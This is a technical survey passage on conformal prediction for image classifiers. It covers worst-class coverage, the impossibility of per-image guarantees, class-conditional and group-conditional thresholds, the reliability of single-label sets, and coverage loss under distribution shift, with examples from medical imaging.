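The largest of the four networks, DINOv2-G, looks best by the usual measures because it is the most accurate and has the smallest LAC sets on average, but for one class those sets miss the true label three times out of four. Worst-class coverage under LAC doesn't fall steadily as the networks get larger, since DINOv2-B does better than DINOv2-S. On CIFAR-100, the worst class under LAC had 68.9% coverage with DINOv2-S and 58.3% with DINOv2-G. Under APS, the two networks were about equal, at 76.1% and 77.6%.

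Fillioux and colleagues attribute LAC's uneven coverage to its single fixed threshold. That would also explain why higher accuracy can reduce coverage in the worst classes. DINOv2-G ranks the true label first for about 87% of images, so LAC needs only about three more percentage points to reach 90% coverage, and most sets can stay at one label. In a class that the network usually misclassifies, a one-label set usually misses the true label. DINOv2-S needs about ten more points, which requires a lower threshold that also admits some of the true labels in its worst classes.

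Chance probably explains part of the shortfall, as with the earlier coverage gaps. But with 25 test images per class, half of ImageNet's standard validation set, chance alone would lower the smallest of the 1,000 values only to about 67%, far above 24%. The labels may also contribute to the shortfall in some classes. For example, ImageNet lists "sunglass" and "sunglasses" separately, and a photograph gives a network almost no basis for choosing between them.

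RAPS can cover a difficult class too rarely because its penalty keeps prediction sets small. To test this on CIFAR-100, Fillioux and colleagues found each network's worst-covered class under RAPS and measured the same class's coverage under APS. Coverage was higher under APS, and the difference was larger for the less accurate networks, which often rank the true label too low for RAPS to include it.

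Larger prediction sets don't always give the worst class better coverage. On ImageNet, APS sets for a Vision Transformer with ordinary supervised training averaged 38.75 labels, but they included the true label for only 49.5% of images in its worst class. MetaCLIP, a CLIP-type model with almost the same accuracy, averaged 9.43 labels and had 53.5% coverage in its worst class.

In medicine, a class with low coverage may be the one that matters most. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, trained five ResNet-34 networks on HAM10K, a collection of skin images with seven diagnoses, and ran APS with 500 calibration images. Overall coverage met the target, and coverage of nevi (ordinary moles), the most common class, exceeded it. Coverage of the other six classes, including melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, was below the target.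 A clinic would want higher coverage for melanoma than for nevi, since missing a melanoma does much more harm than taking an unnecessary second look at a mole.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every image

The ideal would be a guarantee for each image separately:

$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every distribution and almost every } x$$

Lei and Wasserman (2012) proved in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* that no useful method can guarantee the target coverage at every input from a finite sample if the inputs vary continuously. For numerical predictions, the intervals would have to be infinitely long. Vovk (2012) showed in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that for classification, every label, however absurd, would have to enter the set with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ at almost every input. With 1,000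 labels and a 90% target, the sets would therefore hold at least 900 labels on average, as many as a random score produces.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a method leaves "cat" out of the sets for a certain kind of fox photograph more than 10% of the time. Suppose also that a second world differs from ours only in a tiny region around one such photograph, where every image shows a cat. If the region is small enough, the calibration set will almost certainly contain no image from it in either world. The method will therefore still leave out "cat" more than 10% of the time in the second world, although "cat" is now the true label. This breaks the guarantee, which has to hold in both worlds, so a method with the guarantee can't leave out "cat" that often in ours. The same argument applies to every other label.

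Returning all the labels 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise, regardless of the image, satisfies the condition exactly. Barber and colleagues mention the equivalent method for numerical predictions and call it meaningless.

The theorem does not apply to inputs whose exact value has a positive probability of occurring. Vovk notes that for such inputs, a method could use only calibration examples with the same input. Digital images technically qualify, because a grid of pixels can be filled in only finitely many ways, but no calibration set will contain enough copies of a new photograph.

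Conditional coverage can also be approximated by assuming that label probabilities change smoothly from one image to similar ones. Calibration images similar to a new image are then informative about its label, and Lei and Wasserman construct prediction bands whose conditional coverage approaches the target as the data grow. For any fixed number of images, the conditional coverage is only approximate, and how close it gets to the target depends on a smoothness that nobody can verify for photographs.

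A weaker requirement would be 90% coverage for every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the images, however the group is defined. Barber and colleagues show that marginal coverage of $1-\alpha\delta$ is enough for this, but that no method can do essentially better for numerical predictions. With one definite label per image, a simple example shows why. Suppose the sets miss the true label on 10% of images, and a group contains all of those images plus enough others to make up 20% of the total. Coverage in this group is only 50%. For every group of this size to have 90% coverage, the sets can miss the true label on at most 2% of all images, which means marginal coverage of at least 98%.

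With an overconfident network, raising the coverage target can add many unlikely labels to the prediction sets. For the network with 95% accuracy in the earlier example, raising the target from 90% to 98% lowered the probability a label needs to be included from 0.99 to 0.0005.

It therefore matters which groups the guarantee has to cover. Even if it only has to cover groups of similar images, there can be too many of them. Suppose each group contains the images within some distance of a central image, measured pixel by pixel. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. For numerical predictions from continuous inputs with that many dimensions, a theorem by Barber and colleagues implies that a method with fewer than about 75,000 calibration examples can do no better than the stricter marginal target.

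### A threshold for each class

Guarantees are possible for parts of the data that a user names in advance and that supply enough examples. For classes, the method is simple. Vovk describes a version of conformal prediction that compares each candidate label only with calibration examples of that class. If class $y$ has $n_y$ calibration images, its threshold $\hat q_y$ is the $\lceil (n_y+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest of their scores, and the set for image $x$ is

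$$C(x) = \{\, y : s(x,y) \le \hat q_y \,\}$$

For exchangeable data, every class then has coverage of at least $1-\alpha$. The target can also differ between classes, for example 99% for melanoma and 90% for moles. Vovk gives the example of spam filters, where marking a real message as spam is usually much worse than letting spam through.

Calibrating each class separately is difficult when some classes have few images, because the minimum size of a calibration set applies to each class. That minimum is nine images for a 90% target, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. If a class has fewer, every prediction set includes its label.

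Of the 10,015 images in HAM10K, 6,705 show moles, 1,113 melanomas and 115 dermatofibromas, which are harmless growths. A random calibration sample of 500 would contain about 335 moles, 56 melanomas and 6 dermatofibromas. Six examples are too few to calibrate a class separately at a 90% target, so dermatofibroma would appear in every patient's prediction set.

When a class has barely more than the minimum number of calibration images, its threshold is unstable. With ten images, the threshold is the largest of the ten scores, so a single unusual image can determine how often the label is included in prediction sets. The guarantee still holds on average over possible calibration sets, but for one set in twenty the class's actual coverage would be below 74%. With 100 images, it would typically be between 85% and 95%. For ImageNet, 100 images per class means 100,000 labelled images, twice the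 size of the standard validation set.

An overconfident network makes class thresholds less useful even when there is enough data. With 56 melanomas, the threshold is the 52nd smallest score. If the network is confidently wrong about several melanomas, the true label's probability at that threshold might be only 0.01. The prediction set then includes melanoma for every mole to which the network gives at least a 1% chance of melanoma. Coverage for melanoma reaches 90%, but the doctor sees the label so often that it may no longer be informative.

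Mehrtens and colleagues also object that anyone who has collected that many images of rare conditions might do better to use them to improve the classifier. As a compromise, *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* proposes pooling classes with similar scores and giving each pool one threshold. This needs fewer images per class, but the guarantee applies to the pool as a whole, not to each class in it.

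### Thresholds for overlapping groups

The same method works for groups of images, such as those from each of five hospitals, if every image belongs to exactly one group. But real groups overlap, since a patient can be over 70, have dark skin and attend a particular hospital. Giving each combination its own threshold would soon leave most combinations with hardly any images.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, avoid the need to split the data. They start from the fact that exact conditional coverage is equivalent to

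$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[f(X)\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}\{Y \in C(X)\} - (1-\alpha)\bigr)\Bigr] = 0 \quad \text{for every function } f$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{Y \in C(X)\}$ is 1 if the set contains the true label and 0 if it doesn't. The function $f$ gives more weight to some images than to others. Demanding the equation only for constant functions gives marginal coverage. Adding a function that is 1 inside a group and 0 outside gives coverage for that group, and the groups may overlap.

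The threshold is a sum, with one term for each group that the image belongs to. A patient over 70 at hospital A might get 0.80 for the hospital plus 0.12 for the age group, for a threshold of 0.92. A regression on the calibration scores sets the terms. With a 90% target, it penalizes a threshold that is too low for a score nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. If everyone had the same threshold, the 90% quantile would minimize the total penalty, as in ordinary conformal prediction. With a term for each group, minimizing the total penalty puts about 90% of the scores below the threshold within every group. The regression also includes the new image, with each candidate score in turn, which makes the guarantee exact for finite samples.

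For each group $G$ in a list of $m$ groups, coverage satisfies

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \mathbb{P}\bigl(Y \in C(X) \mid X \in G\bigr) \;\le\; 1-\alpha + \frac{m}{(n+1)\,\mathbb{P}(X \in G)}$$

The upper bound requires scores without ties. Its last term is roughly the number of groups divided by the number of calibration images in the group. With 20 groups and 2,000 calibration images, a group that makes up a quarter of the data can exceed the target by at most 4 points. For a group that makes up 1%, the bound is above 100% and says nothing. Getting that group to within 4 points would take about 50,000 calibration images, 500 of them from the group. The lower bound holds in any case, so a rare group can count on its 90%, but possibly with sets so long that they are useless. (A version with a random term gives exactly 90% in every group.)

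Gibbs and colleagues tested their method on predictions of violent crime rates in US communities, with 650 calibration examples. Ordinary conformal prediction reached 90% coverage only on average, while their method also reached it when they weighted communities by each of four racial groups' share of the population.

These groups can depend on the image but not on its label, so "melanomas in patients over 70" can't be one of them. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) removes this restriction by letting the threshold depend on the candidate label too. It also allows partial membership, so an estimated probability can be used if nobody recorded a patient's skin tone. Its main method fits one regression for all new images, whereas Gibbs and colleagues update theirs for each one. The trade-off is that coverage is only approximately at the target, and halving the error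 takes four times as many examples per group. The experiments used income data and toxic online comments, so how well the method works on images is still an open question.

These methods protect only the groups on the list. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) makes this criticism of Gibbs and colleagues' method, and adds that the stronger guarantee can make sets larger and less useful. Vovk's construction can protect even the group of most interest here, the images that the network misclassifies. It needs one threshold for top-ranked labels, computed from correctly classified calibration images, and another for all other labels, computed from misclassified ones. Misclassified images then have at least 90% coverage.

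How large the sets become depends on how confident the network is when it is wrong. The earlier network with 95% accuracy misclassified 50 of its 1,000 calibration images, so the threshold for lower-ranked labels would be the 46th smallest of those 50 scores. At that score, the true label's probability would be lower than the 0.0005 that the 98% target required. Every lower-ranked label at least that probable would enter the set, even on correctly classified images, because the method can't identify which new images the network has misclassified.

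## Whether a small set means a trustworthy prediction

Many users of prediction sets automatically accept the label when a set has only one, and send the other images to a person. Mehrtens and colleagues found medical papers that use conformal prediction this way to raise a classifier's accuracy. The 90% guarantee is an average over all images, so it doesn't ensure that 90% of single-label sets are correct, even though such a set looks like a definite answer with that guarantee.

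### What the guarantee implies for singletons

A prediction set misses the true label if it is empty, if it holds one wrong label, or if it holds several wrong labels. Together, these misses make up at most a share $\alpha$ of all images. In the worst case they are all wrong singletons, so

$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(Y \notin C(X) \mid |C(X)| = 1\bigr) \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{\mathbb{P}(|C(X)| = 1)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.10$, at most 10.5% of singletons are wrong if 95% of the sets are singletons, but up to half could be wrong if only 20% are. A smaller $\alpha$ doesn't necessarily lower this limit, because it also makes singletons rarer. If halving $\alpha$ also halves the share of singletons, the limit stays the same.

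Mehrtens and colleagues give a two-class example in which the limit reaches 100%. With a 90% target, 80% of the sets might be correct singletons, 10% wrong singletons and 10% sets with both labels. Coverage is also 90% if 90% of the sets hold both labels and the other 10% are all wrong singletons. LAC would produce the second result for a network that gives 0.99 to the wrong label on just under 10% of images and splits its probability 0.6 to 0.4 on the rest. A network whose most confident predictions are all wrong is unlikely, but the coverage guarantee does not rule it out.

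Empty sets lower the limit, because each one uses up one of the permitted misses. The numerator then becomes $\alpha$ minus the share of empty sets. In the earlier example of a network with 95% accuracy, 948 of 1,000 sets were singletons and 52 were empty, so the limit is (0.10 − 0.052)/0.948, or 5.1%. The actual error rate among the singletons was 47/948, or 5.0%, the same as the network's error rate on all images, so accepting only singletons did not lower the error rate. In the other version of that example, where the network was less confident in its errors, no singleton was wrong.

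### Singletons on two medical datasets

Mehrtens and colleagues tested how often singletons are right. Their five networks for the HAM10K skin images were 77.76% accurate. They trained five more on CAMELYON17, which consists of microscope slides of tissue from five clinics. These networks classified 256-by-256-pixel patches of the slides as tumor or normal tissue with 97.56% accuracy.

APS was run on each network with ten random calibration sets (1,000 images each for CAMELYON17) and coverage targets ranging from the network's accuracy to 100%. On both CAMELYON17 and HAM10K, overall coverage matched the target when the test and calibration images came from the same source. When coverage on HAM10K was measured separately for each prediction-set size, it differed considerably between sizes, and single-label sets contained the true label more often than the target required.

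So singletons were more reliable than the guarantee alone would suggest. Mehrtens and colleagues attribute this to the network's confidence rather than to the conformal step. Networks are usually more accurate when they are confident, and confident predictions tend to get small sets. Conformal prediction doesn't control the number or accuracy of singletons. In their view, a user might as well select the most confident predictions directly.

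One version of APS adds labels from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a threshold. A set then has one label exactly when the top label's probability, the confidence, reaches the threshold, so selecting images with one-label sets is the same as selecting them by confidence. LAC selects differently because it includes every label whose probability reaches a cut-off. If no set is empty, a LAC set has one label when the runner-up's probability is below the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.30, an image with a confidence of 0.40 and many other labels at 0.01 gets one label, while an image with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 gets two, despite its higher confidence. Both rules use only the softmax probabilities, so an error that doesn't show in those probabilities won't show in the set size either.

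Set size can be even less informative when there are few classes. When Mehrtens and colleagues merged the seven skin diagnoses into benign and malignant, the distinction that matters most for treatment, most sets included both. Raising the coverage target made single-class sets even rarer.

### Set size compared with plain confidence

In *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) measured how well set size and confidence each detect errors in seven combinations of dataset and network, without temperature scaling. For each of ten random splits, they calibrated LAC on 5,000 images (2,677 for Caltech-101, which contains photographs of 101 kinds of object) and tested it on 1,000 others. The table shows the AUROC for set size and for confidence, treating a larger set as a sign of lower confidence.

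| Dataset and network | Accuracy | Confidence | Set size, 99% target | Set size, 95% target | Set size, 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 94.4% | 0.917 | 0.887 | 0.563 | 0.236 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | 93.2% | 0.908 | 0.885 | 0.649 | 0.302 |
| Caltech-101, ResNet-34 | 88.4% | 0.824 | 0.781 | 0.744 | 0.578 |
| ImageNet-V2, ResNetV2-50 | 68.9% | 0.834 | 0.747 | 0.816 | 0.827 |
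| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 68.8% | 0.832 | 0.777 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 63.2% | 0.863 | 0.824 | 0.837 | 0.844 |
| ImageNet-V2, ResNet-18 | 57.3% | 0.838 | 0.775 | 0.797 | 0.811 |

Confidence was better in all 21 comparisons. The AUROC of 0.236 for CIFAR-10 is much worse than guessing because the network's accuracy exceeds the 90% target. LAC then gives empty sets to the least confident images, which include many of the errors, so treating a smaller set as a surer prediction ranks these images as the most certain. If empty sets count as the most uncertain, the AUROC rises to 0.764, still well below the 0.917 for confidence. When Chau and colleagues instead filled each empty set with the image's most plausible label, every set had one label, so the AUROC was exactly 0.5.

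Set size performed almost as well as confidence when the target was well above the network's accuracy, because the sizes then varied from image to image. For the four least accurate networks, set size scored only 0.01 to 0.03 lower at the 90% target. Chau and colleagues also rejected the most uncertain images in steps, up to 90% of them, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images across the steps. For the larger ImageNet-V2 network, this average was 87.06% with set size at the 90% target and 86.88% with confidence, a difference smaller than the standard errors. Confidence gave the higher average for the other six networks.

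A single set discards a lot of information because it records only which labels pass one threshold. Chau and colleagues therefore propose measures that combine the sets at every target. For each label, they find the error rate $\alpha$ at which it drops out of the set, then compute a weighted sum of these rates over all labels except the top one. With LAC, one such measure reached an AUROC of 0.895 on Caltech-101, against 0.824 for confidence. But the softmax probability of the second-ranked label reached 0.888 without any conformal step, so the network's outputs already provided most of the improvement. With APS, RAPS and a related score, confidence beat all five of their measures on every dataset.

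### Selective classification

If the goal is to accept only predictions that are probably right, Mehrtens and colleagues recommend selective classification. The network answers when its confidence is at least $\lambda$ and otherwise abstains. Labelled images determine $\lambda$ so that, with a chosen probability $1-\delta$ over the draw of those images,

$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(\hat y(X) = Y \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda\bigr) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha$$

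where $\hat y(X)$ is the top-ranked label. The error rate $\alpha$ now applies to the accepted images alone, which is what users of singletons want to know.

Angelopoulos and Bates find the cut-off by starting with a high value of $\lambda$ that still leaves enough calibration images above it. They count the errors among those images and calculate an upper limit for the true error rate at the chosen $\delta$. They then lower $\lambda$ for as long as this limit stays at or below $\alpha$.

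The upper limit on the error rate can be low only if the method accepts enough calibration images. Even if the network makes no error on $m$ accepted images, we can be 90% sure only that its error rate is below $1 - 0.1^{1/m}$. Guaranteeing an error rate below 5% therefore takes at least 45 accepted images without an error, and guaranteeing 1% takes at least 230. With 500 calibration images, as for HAM10K, the 1% guarantee would require the network to be right on all of the 46% of images where it is most confident.

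Mehrtens and colleagues observed this limit when they let the network abstain on more images. The guaranteed accuracy rose at first, then fell because too few images remained to estimate it. On CAMELYON17 with 1,000 calibration images, abstaining on more than 40% brought no further gain, but with 10,000 images they could guarantee higher accuracy. Even when the network makes no errors, fewer accepted images give a weaker guarantee. At $\delta = 0.1$, one can guarantee 99.6% accuracy with no errors among 600 accepted images, but only 98.9% with none among 200.

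Overconfidence alone does no harm here, because the cut-off is chosen using labelled images and can be as high as 0.998 if necessary. But if wrong predictions have the same confidence as correct ones, no cut-off will bring the error rate down to a strict target, and the method abstains on every image. The result is useless, but the failure is obvious, whereas the singleton rule would accept nearly every image from such a network. Selective classification also shares a weakness with marginal coverage, because its guarantee is an average over the accepted images. The guarantee could hold even if most of the accepted melanomas were misdiagnosed as moles.

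### Rejecting every set that isn't a singleton

Others have kept the singleton rule and worked out its error rate. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, treat the case of two labels. A set with both labels always contains the true one and an empty set never does, so the remaining misses must be wrong singletons. If coverage is exactly $1-\alpha$, the limit from the start of this section becomes an equation:

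$$\mathbb{P}(\text{error} \mid \text{singleton}) = \frac{\alpha - \mathbb{P}(\text{empty})}{\mathbb{P}(\text{singleton})}$$

Users can estimate the right-hand side without labels by counting sets. Suppose $\alpha = 0.05$ and 1,000 new images produce 800 singletons and 10 empty sets. About 50 sets should miss the true label. Ten of those are the empty sets, so about 40 singletons should be wrong, or about 5% of the 800. A user can repeat the count for many values of $\alpha$ and choose an acceptable balance between errors and rejected images. With more than two labels, larger sets can also be wrong, so the formula gives only an upper limit.

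The equation is exact if the system learns each true label before the next prediction and breaks ties at random. A deployed classifier usually has one fixed calibration set, whose coverage may fall short of the target. To be sure with probability $1-\delta$ that the overall miss rate is at most $\alpha$, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues run conformal prediction with $n$ calibration examples at the stricter rate

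$$\tilde\alpha = \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 500 examples and $\delta = 0.1$, the correction is 4.8 percentage points. A user who wants at most 5% misses must therefore run the method at 0.2%, which makes the threshold the highest of the 500 scores. With 10,000 examples, the correction falls to 1.1 points. (The paper's formula for the singleton error in this setting has $\tilde\alpha$ in the numerator. Its derivation supports only the larger $\alpha$ there, since the gap between the two is what provides the certainty of $1-\delta$.)

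Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues tested the method on tabular data about chemicals, emails and house prices, not on images. On the chemical data, at most about 40% of the sets from a simple nearest-neighbor classifier were singletons at any value of $\alpha$, so a user would have to reject at least about 60% of the cases. The estimated error rate was also noisy at high values of $\alpha$, where many sets are empty and few singletons remain.

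This guarantee holds even if the network is overconfident, but overconfidence can make the rule pointless. If the network's errors are as confident as its correct predictions, singletons are wrong about as often as the network is overall. The estimate would show this, which is an advantage over accepting singletons without counting the empty sets.

### Sets designed to have one label

Another response is to produce more singletons. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2026), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, argue that a set with two or more labels often means extra work for a person, so average size is the wrong thing to minimize. Their score comes from minimizing a mixture of two costs:

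$$\mathbb{P}(|C(X)| > 1) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\,|C(X)|$$

A very large $\lambda$ gives LAC. With $\lambda = 0$, only the first penalty counts, and once a set has two labels, adding the other 998 doesn't increase it. The method then returns the top label if the confidence is high enough and all the labels otherwise. Wang and colleagues recommend a value in between, which they choose on separate tuning images at the point where producing more singletons starts to increase the average set size much faster.

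They tested the method with a 95% target on 100 random splits of each dataset. Each ImageNet split had 10,000 images for tuning, 20,000 for calibration and 20,000 for evaluation. TissueMNIST contains microscope images of kidney cells in eight classes. Fewer than 0.01% of the prediction sets were empty, so nearly every set without multiple labels was a singleton. The last column gives the limit derived above, which is 0.05 divided by the share of singletons.

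| Dataset and network | Method | Average size | Singletons | Limit on singleton errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | LAC | 2.27 | 53.4% | 9.4% |
| | Mixture | 2.48 | 63.0% | 7.9% |
| | $\lambda = 0$ | 249 | 75.1% | 6.7% |
| ImageNet, ViT-H/14 | LAC | 1.29 | 77.6% | 6.4% |
| | Mixture | 1.36 | 82.5% | 6.1% |
| | $\lambda = 0$ | 136 | 86.5% | 5.8% |
| TissueMNIST, ResNet-50 | LAC | 2.65 | 21.2% | 23.6% |
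| | Mixture | 2.85 | 36.2% | 13.8% |
| | $\lambda = 0$ | 4.93 | 43.8% | 11.4% |

The mixture produced many more singletons for a small increase in average size. Like any other score, it guarantees only marginal coverage. Having more singletons lowers the upper limit on their error rate, but their actual error rate may well rise. With LAC, some of the 5% of misses occur in larger sets. The additional singletons probably come from images to which LAC gave several labels, and the top label is more often wrong on those images.

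With $\lambda = 0$, the limit is also the actual error rate. A set with all the labels always contains the correct one, so every miss is a wrong singleton. On TissueMNIST, about 11% of the singletons must therefore have been wrong, although all the sets together had 95% coverage. This version is a confidence cut-off, like selective classification, but it limits errors to 5% of all images rather than 5% of the accepted ones.

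Wang and colleagues also tried choosing $\lambda$ to make coverage similar across set sizes. For the ResNet152, coverage in the worst group of set sizes then differed from 95% by 3.9 points on average, compared with 19.7 points for LAC. This implies that singletons were right at least about 91% of the time. That measurement is reassuring for this network, but it isn't a guarantee. An overconfident network could also get a perfect score on the share of singletons, as the earlier network that gave 0.99 to every image would.

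### Controlling errors among the sets that people see

*Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (Solomon, Roquain and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets the user define which sets are informative, such as those with at most two labels or those that exclude "healthy". The method reports only informative sets and refers the remaining cases for other action, such as a further medical test. It guarantees that the false coverage rate (FCR), the expected share of reported sets that miss the true label, is at most $\alpha$.

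The method has to decide whether to report a set for an image and, if so, which one. It gives each informative set $C$ a value that depends on its estimated probability $\hat p$ of containing the true label, its size and a strictness $\mu$ that is the same for all images:

$$\frac{\hat p}{|C|} + \mu\,\bigl(\hat p - (1-\alpha)\bigr)$$

The method picks the set with the highest value and reports it if that value is positive. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and the network gives three labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The top label alone has value 0.5 − 0.4$\mu$, and the top two together have value 0.4 − 0.1$\mu$. The method reports one label when the strictness $\mu$ is below 1/3, two labels when it is between 1/3 and 4, and nothing when it is 4 or more. It uses calibration images to find the lowest strictness at which the estimated share of reported sets that miss the true label is at most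 $\alpha$.

If only singletons are informative, the procedure reduces to a cut-off on confidence. It then resembles selective classification, but it limits the average error rate over repeated calibration sets and batches of test images, without the separate probability $\delta$. The guarantee also requires a whole batch of test images. A variant handles images that arrive one at a time, but with finite samples it guarantees only that it reports a wrong set for at most a share $\alpha$ of all images. Ordinary conformal prediction already guarantees this for wrong singletons. Solomon and colleagues prove the stronger guarantee for this variant only in the limit of large training and calibration samples.

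Overconfidence can force this method to report either all of the high-confidence sets or none. A set with an estimated probability of at least $1-\alpha$ has a positive value at every strictness, so the method can't drop it by being stricter. If the network gives many wrong labels a probability of 0.99, even the greatest strictness may leave too many misses, and the method then reports no sets. For singletons, Solomon and colleagues avoid this by also searching cut-offs above $1-\alpha$. Unlike LAC, the method depends on the size of the probabilities as well as their order, so confidence calibration can help directly.

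In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Solomon and colleagues used half of the 1,000 calibration images for vector scaling and the other half to set the strictness. With a 10% error limit, reporting the top label whenever it was informative led to an error rate far above 10%. Their own method met the limit and reported more useful sets than earlier methods with the same guarantee. Building ordinary conformal sets and then keeping only the informative ones also happened to keep the error rate below 10%. In simulated data with a 5% limit, the same filtering exceeded the limit under many conditions, so its result on CIFAR-10 isn't reliable.

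### How people use prediction sets

A set that isn't accepted automatically can still be useful if it helps a person choose the right label. On a statistics blog, Jessica Hullman describes a controlled experiment from her lab, *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. Participants labelled photographs in one of four conditions: without help, with a model's top label and its softmax probability, with the top ten labels and their probabilities, or with a conformal set that had a 95% coverage target.

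On photographs like those the model had trained on, the conformal sets offered little advantage over showing people the top label or the top ten labels, and for some types of image they lowered accuracy. The sets averaged about 11 labels for easy images and 30 for hard ones. On altered photographs, people were slightly more accurate with the sets, even though these averaged about 17 labels for easy images and 61 for hard ones. But the sets contained the true label for 95% of the altered images in the test, compared with 83% for the top ten labels and 70% for the top label. The benefit may therefore have come from higher coverage, not from differences in set size. Because the sets were so long, the experiment also can't show how much people trust a set with only one label.

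Other experiments have been more favorable. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) found that people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-length lists that had the same coverage. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) used 715 multiple-choice questionnaires, made from photographs in 16 categories and sets from a VGG-19 network. The experiment tested every set that conformal prediction could produce for each photograph. People were more accurate on the same photograph when the set was shorter, except on very easy photographs.

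Small sets may help simply because they remove wrong options, which they can do even if their size doesn't reflect how difficult the image is. They can't help in this way when the true label is missing, as when the classifier is confident in a wrong label and the set contains only that label.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best use of a prediction set is underdefined, unlike that of a calibrated probability. For example, a doctor who sees the set {mole, melanoma} can't tell from it whether the probability of melanoma is 30%, which makes a biopsy an easy decision, or 0.1%, in which case a biopsy may do more harm than good. The doctor could use a well-calibrated probability to weigh the harm of a biopsy against the harm of a missed melanoma, but couldn't use the sets' 90% coverage in its place.

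## What happens when deployed images differ from the calibration images

Every coverage guarantee so far has required the deployed images to be exchangeable with the calibration images. In practice, deployed images may come from another hospital, a new camera or a different season, a change known as a distribution shift. Conformal prediction computes its threshold before deployment, so the threshold stays the same when the images change. Coverage may then fall below the target, and without further assumptions there is no limit on how far it can fall.

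### How sets stay small while coverage falls

Suppose a network classifies 85% of its calibration images correctly, and LAC uses a probability cut-off of 0.20 to reach 90% coverage. After deployment, fog reduces accuracy to 60%. For example, the network misclassifies a foggy photograph of a fox, giving 0.93 to wolf, 0.04 to fox, 0.02 to dog and 0.01 to cat. Only wolf reaches the cut-off, so the prediction set is {wolf}, which omits the correct label. If most errors are this confident, coverage falls to little more than 60%, yet the sets stay about as small as before.

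Another network could have the same accuracy and cut-off but become less confident in fog. For the same photograph, it might give 0.38 to wolf, 0.32 to fox, 0.22 to dog and 0.08 to cat. Its top label is also wrong, but its set, {wolf, fox, dog}, contains the true label and is large enough to show the user that the prediction is uncertain. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026), which proposes energy-based scores, recommends that unfamiliar images get either a larger set or an empty one. Standard conformal prediction doesn't ensure either result, and even the less confident network has no coverage guarantee in fog.

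Both patterns appear in an experiment by Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*. They calibrated classifiers for 80% coverage on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, then changed the images' appearance and added noise. A label's score was the highest logit among the other labels minus its own logit. With this score, an average set size below 1 means every set is a singleton or empty, so the last two columns can be calculated from the coverage and the average size.

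| Dataset | Noise strength | Coverage | Average set size | Empty sets | Wrong singletons, as a share of all singletons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.7 | 72.1% | 0.73 | 27% | 1% |
| MNIST | 1.6 | 37.2% | 0.45 | 55% | 17% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 23.9% | 0.41 | 59% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 75.9% | 0.91 | 9% | 17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 51.5% | 0.86 | 14% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 30.0% | 0.83 | 17% | 64% |

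On MNIST, someone who saw only the sets would notice a problem, because more than half were empty at the two higher noise levels. On CIFAR-10, the sets changed little, although the share of wrong singletons rose from 17% to 64%.

### Why set size can't show which case holds

An operator sees the images and the sets but not the true labels, so stable set sizes could mean either that the shift is harmless or that the network is making many confident errors. Suppose the slides from a new hospital include an unusual kind of tissue, and the network assigns it a low probability of tumor. The tissue might be healthy, or it might be a tumor that the network doesn't recognize. The images, the network's outputs and the sets are the same in both cases, but in the second case the sets leave out the correct label, tumor.

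*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves that labelled images from the old setting and unlimited unlabelled images from the new one can't, in general, determine the threshold each class needs. A method that covers tumors whether the unusual tissue is tumor or healthy has to include "tumor" in the prediction sets for that tissue, which makes them needlessly large if the tissue is healthy. The theorem allows any relation between images and labels in the new setting, so methods without new labels can still work if they assume something about that relation.

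Tests can detect that the data have changed, but they don't measure how much coverage has fallen. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) studied eight supply-chain prediction tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight, but the loss of coverage ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points and had almost no correlation with the size of the detected shift. In the tasks that lost the most coverage, the prediction sets shrank as coverage fell. The study used decision-tree models on tabular data, so the problem isn't specific to images or neural networks.

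### New hospitals and new label frequencies

Mehrtens and colleagues tested a realistic shift by training their CAMELYON17 tumor classifiers on slides from centers 1, 3 and 5, then applying them to slides from centers 2 and 4. APS met its coverage target at the original centers but missed it at the new ones. Computing a new threshold from 1,000 labelled images from the new centers brought coverage back to the target without changing the networks.

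A new threshold restores coverage by making the sets large enough to make up for the network's errors. In the CIFAR-10 experiment above, a threshold calculated from newly labelled images brought coverage back to 80% at the strongest noise, but the average set then contained 5.06 of the ten labels. Mehrtens and colleagues also warn that collecting new labels for every site could be very burdensome.

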